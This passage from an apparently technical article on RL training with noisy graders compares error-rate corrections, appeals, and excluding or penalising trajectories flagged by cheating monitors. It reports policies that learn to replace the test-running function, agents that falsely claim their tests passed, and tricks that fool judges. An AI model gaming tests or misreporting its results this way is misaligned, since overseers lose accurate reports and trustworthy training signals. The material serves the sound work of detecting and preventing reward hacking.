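Cai's group also proposes a *forward correction*, which requires only the false-negative rate. Accepted attempts are weighted by that rate, and rejected ones by the rate minus 1. With a rate of 0.1, the weights are 0.1 and −0.9. The average weight is then 0 for good attempts and −0.7 for bad ones, so the policy learns by moving away from bad attempts.

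Both weights are the original reward minus 0.9. In online training, subtracting a constant doesn't change the average direction of learning, which probably explains why wrong estimates of the false-negative rate barely affected this method. Using these weights on a fixed dataset would be risky. In the example with 1,000 attempts, 93% of the total absolute weight would go to pushing the policy away from rejected trajectories.

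In one experiment, the grader rejected a larger share of right answers in some formats than in others. The untrained model solved 20.3% of problems, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. Training with the backward correction raised this to 31.2% and with the forward correction to 31.9%, while ordinary GRPO lowered it to 17.6%. But $J$ was at least 0.35 for every format, so according to the theory, ordinary GRPO should also have improved the model. Some of the difference may therefore come from skipping the standardisation rather than from correcting the error rates.

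### Appeal some of the verdicts

Error rates change during training, so Cai's group estimate the false-negative rate as training proceeds. A rule-based checker compares each answer with the answer key, and a small language model rechecks a random 10% of the rejections. Suppose the checker accepts 300 of 1,000 attempts and the model overturns 7 of the 70 rejections it rechecks. Then about 70 of the 700 rejections were wrong, and the false-negative rate is 70/370, or 19%.

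The table shows average accuracy on the six benchmarks after training. "Appeals" means that successful appeals earned a reward but the weights stayed uncorrected.

| Model | Untrained | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Appeals | Appeals and forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
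| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

Appeals with the forward correction beat the rule-based checker by 1.4 to 2.4 points. They added little compute, about 8,300 calls to a 1.5-billion-parameter model in one run. But the advantage disappeared for two of the four models when each got eight tries per problem.

Appeals alone did worse than the checker for three of the four models, probably because the second judge accepted wrong answers. In a separate sample of 500 solutions, the rule-based checker wrongly rejected 52 and wrongly accepted none, while a language-model verifier wrongly accepted 168. If the second judge is this lenient, it will also overestimate the first one's false-negative rate.

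Most judges of agent trajectories err by accepting failed attempts, so appeals would usually be more useful for accepted trajectories than for rejected ones. A developer should send a sample of accepted trajectories to a stricter check, such as a fresh test run.

### Exclude flagged trajectories or penalise them

Some developers add a monitor that flags suspected cheating. They can then exclude flagged attempts from training or lower their reward. The December 2025 benchmark that tested inoculation prompting in online training also compared these two options.

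The policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GRPO on programming problems. It could cheat by writing its own version of the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, it ended up cheating in about 79% of test attempts. The experiments included several monitors, with three training runs for each combination of monitor and response.

With a perfect monitor, penalizing cheats kept cheating near zero, while excluding them let it rise slowly to 0.9%. Exclusion removed every successful cheat but left in correct programs that also tried to replace the test function, so the policy kept learning to attempt the replacement.

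Penalties also worked better than exclusion when the monitor was imperfect. A prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 was right only about half the time during training, but it flagged roughly 85–95% of the cheating. Penalties based on its flags still gave some protection, whereas the model learned to cheat in two of the three runs with exclusion. Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs with exclusion and one with penalties.

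Penalties also punish honest attempts that the monitor flags by mistake. At equal monitor accuracy, policies trained with exclusion scored about 2.3 points higher on programming than those trained with penalties.

A penalty can also be too small. Here a program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting, and the penalty was 3. If the monitor catches 90% of cheating, a cheat earns on average

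$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

which is more than the 0.5 for an honest program that fails. To make cheating worse than honest failure, the penalty has to exceed the reward for passing divided by the detection rate, or 3.33 in this case. If the monitor caught only half of the cheating, the penalty would have to exceed 6.

Exclusion has a different weakness. In one run, the monitor flagged more than half of all attempts, so the cheating it missed had a large influence in the small batch that remained.

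In SFT on a fixed dataset, excluding a trajectory means filtering it out, and penalising it means giving it a negative weight. Exclusion is the safer default here because the policy can't retry a cheat and earn a reward for it between updates. This protection weakens if the developer repeats the pipeline, so they should then watch for attempts to cheat as well as successful ones.

### When every judge makes the same mistake

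If every judge accepts an agent's false claim that all its tests passed, grading again or using a larger panel gives the same verdict. A filter that requires agreement will rank these trajectories among the most reliable. Clustering the scores doesn't help either if the error is larger than the gap between grades.

Correcting for average error rates also fails. With the rates from the earlier example, an attempt that the judge always accepts gets 1.14 every time, while a good attempt averages 1, so training still favours the false claim. Gupta and Joshi report that in Zhu and Kang's experiment, where the answer keys contained the model's own typical mistakes, the forward correction failed even with the true error rates. Only rechecking the keys solved the problem.

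A more accurate judge may not improve the trained policy much. Gupta and Joshi describe a verifier that classified answers far better than a standard rule-based checker but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

Repairing the grader often takes less work than correcting its scores. In one study, checking 16 attempts per programming task showed which incomplete test suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of those false positives. In another, closing loopholes in the graders for tool-using agents reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

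Developers can also train a judge on known tricks. For judges that sometimes accepted empty answers, this training reduced false positives from 655 to 42 on average during later training runs and prevented all eight collapses seen with the original judges. But a new search found other tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9–31% of the time.

Occasional access to a trusted grader only partly offsets the harm from noisy scores. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira's group, using a perfect grader at every tenth step delayed learning where it would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing collapse required a perfect grader at every second step. Even then, the policy kept producing the words that had earned false rewards.

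### Stop early and audit again

Limiting optimisation leaves the scores unchanged but gives the policy less opportunity to exploit their errors. In the earlier example of repeated filtering with a rare exploit, the true success rate peaked after four rounds. Stopping after one round would have been safe but missed almost half of the possible gain.

To decide which round to stop at, a developer needs a measure that isn't used to select the training data, such as success on held-out tasks with reliable tests. Training should stop when the judge's acceptance rate keeps rising but success on those tasks doesn't. Liu's experiments showed that a stronger judge from the same model family is a poor substitute for such a measure.

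The held-out set has to be fairly large. In the filtering example, success falls from 95% in round 4 to 91% in round 10. With 200 test attempts per round, the margin of error on that difference is 5 points, so the 4-point decline could be noise. With 500 attempts, the margin is 3.2 points. A decline may become clear only several rounds later, so the developer should save the policy from each round to be able to go back to it.

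A KL penalty slows the drift but, as Liu's experiments also showed, it can't replace this check.

Error rates from the first audit also go out of date. Gupta and Joshi describe a medical experiment in which policies were trained against a weak judge. Of the criteria the judge newly marked as met, the share marked incorrectly rose from 39% to 65% during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

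A correction based on outdated error rates can reward bad attempts. If the judge's false-positive rate rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and the developer keeps using the old rate, bad attempts get an average corrected reward of 0.29 instead of 0.

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own output at the start and end of training. If the pipeline repeats, it makes sense to measure them after every round. A developer who compares two samples of 100 accepted trajectories could miss a fall in precision from 85% to 75%, because the margin of error on the difference is 11 points. With 250 labels per round, the developer would detect it about four times in five.

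Between audits, a script can count known warning signs in every new batch. For the date parser, it could count attempts where the agent reports that the tests passed but the log contains no test run.
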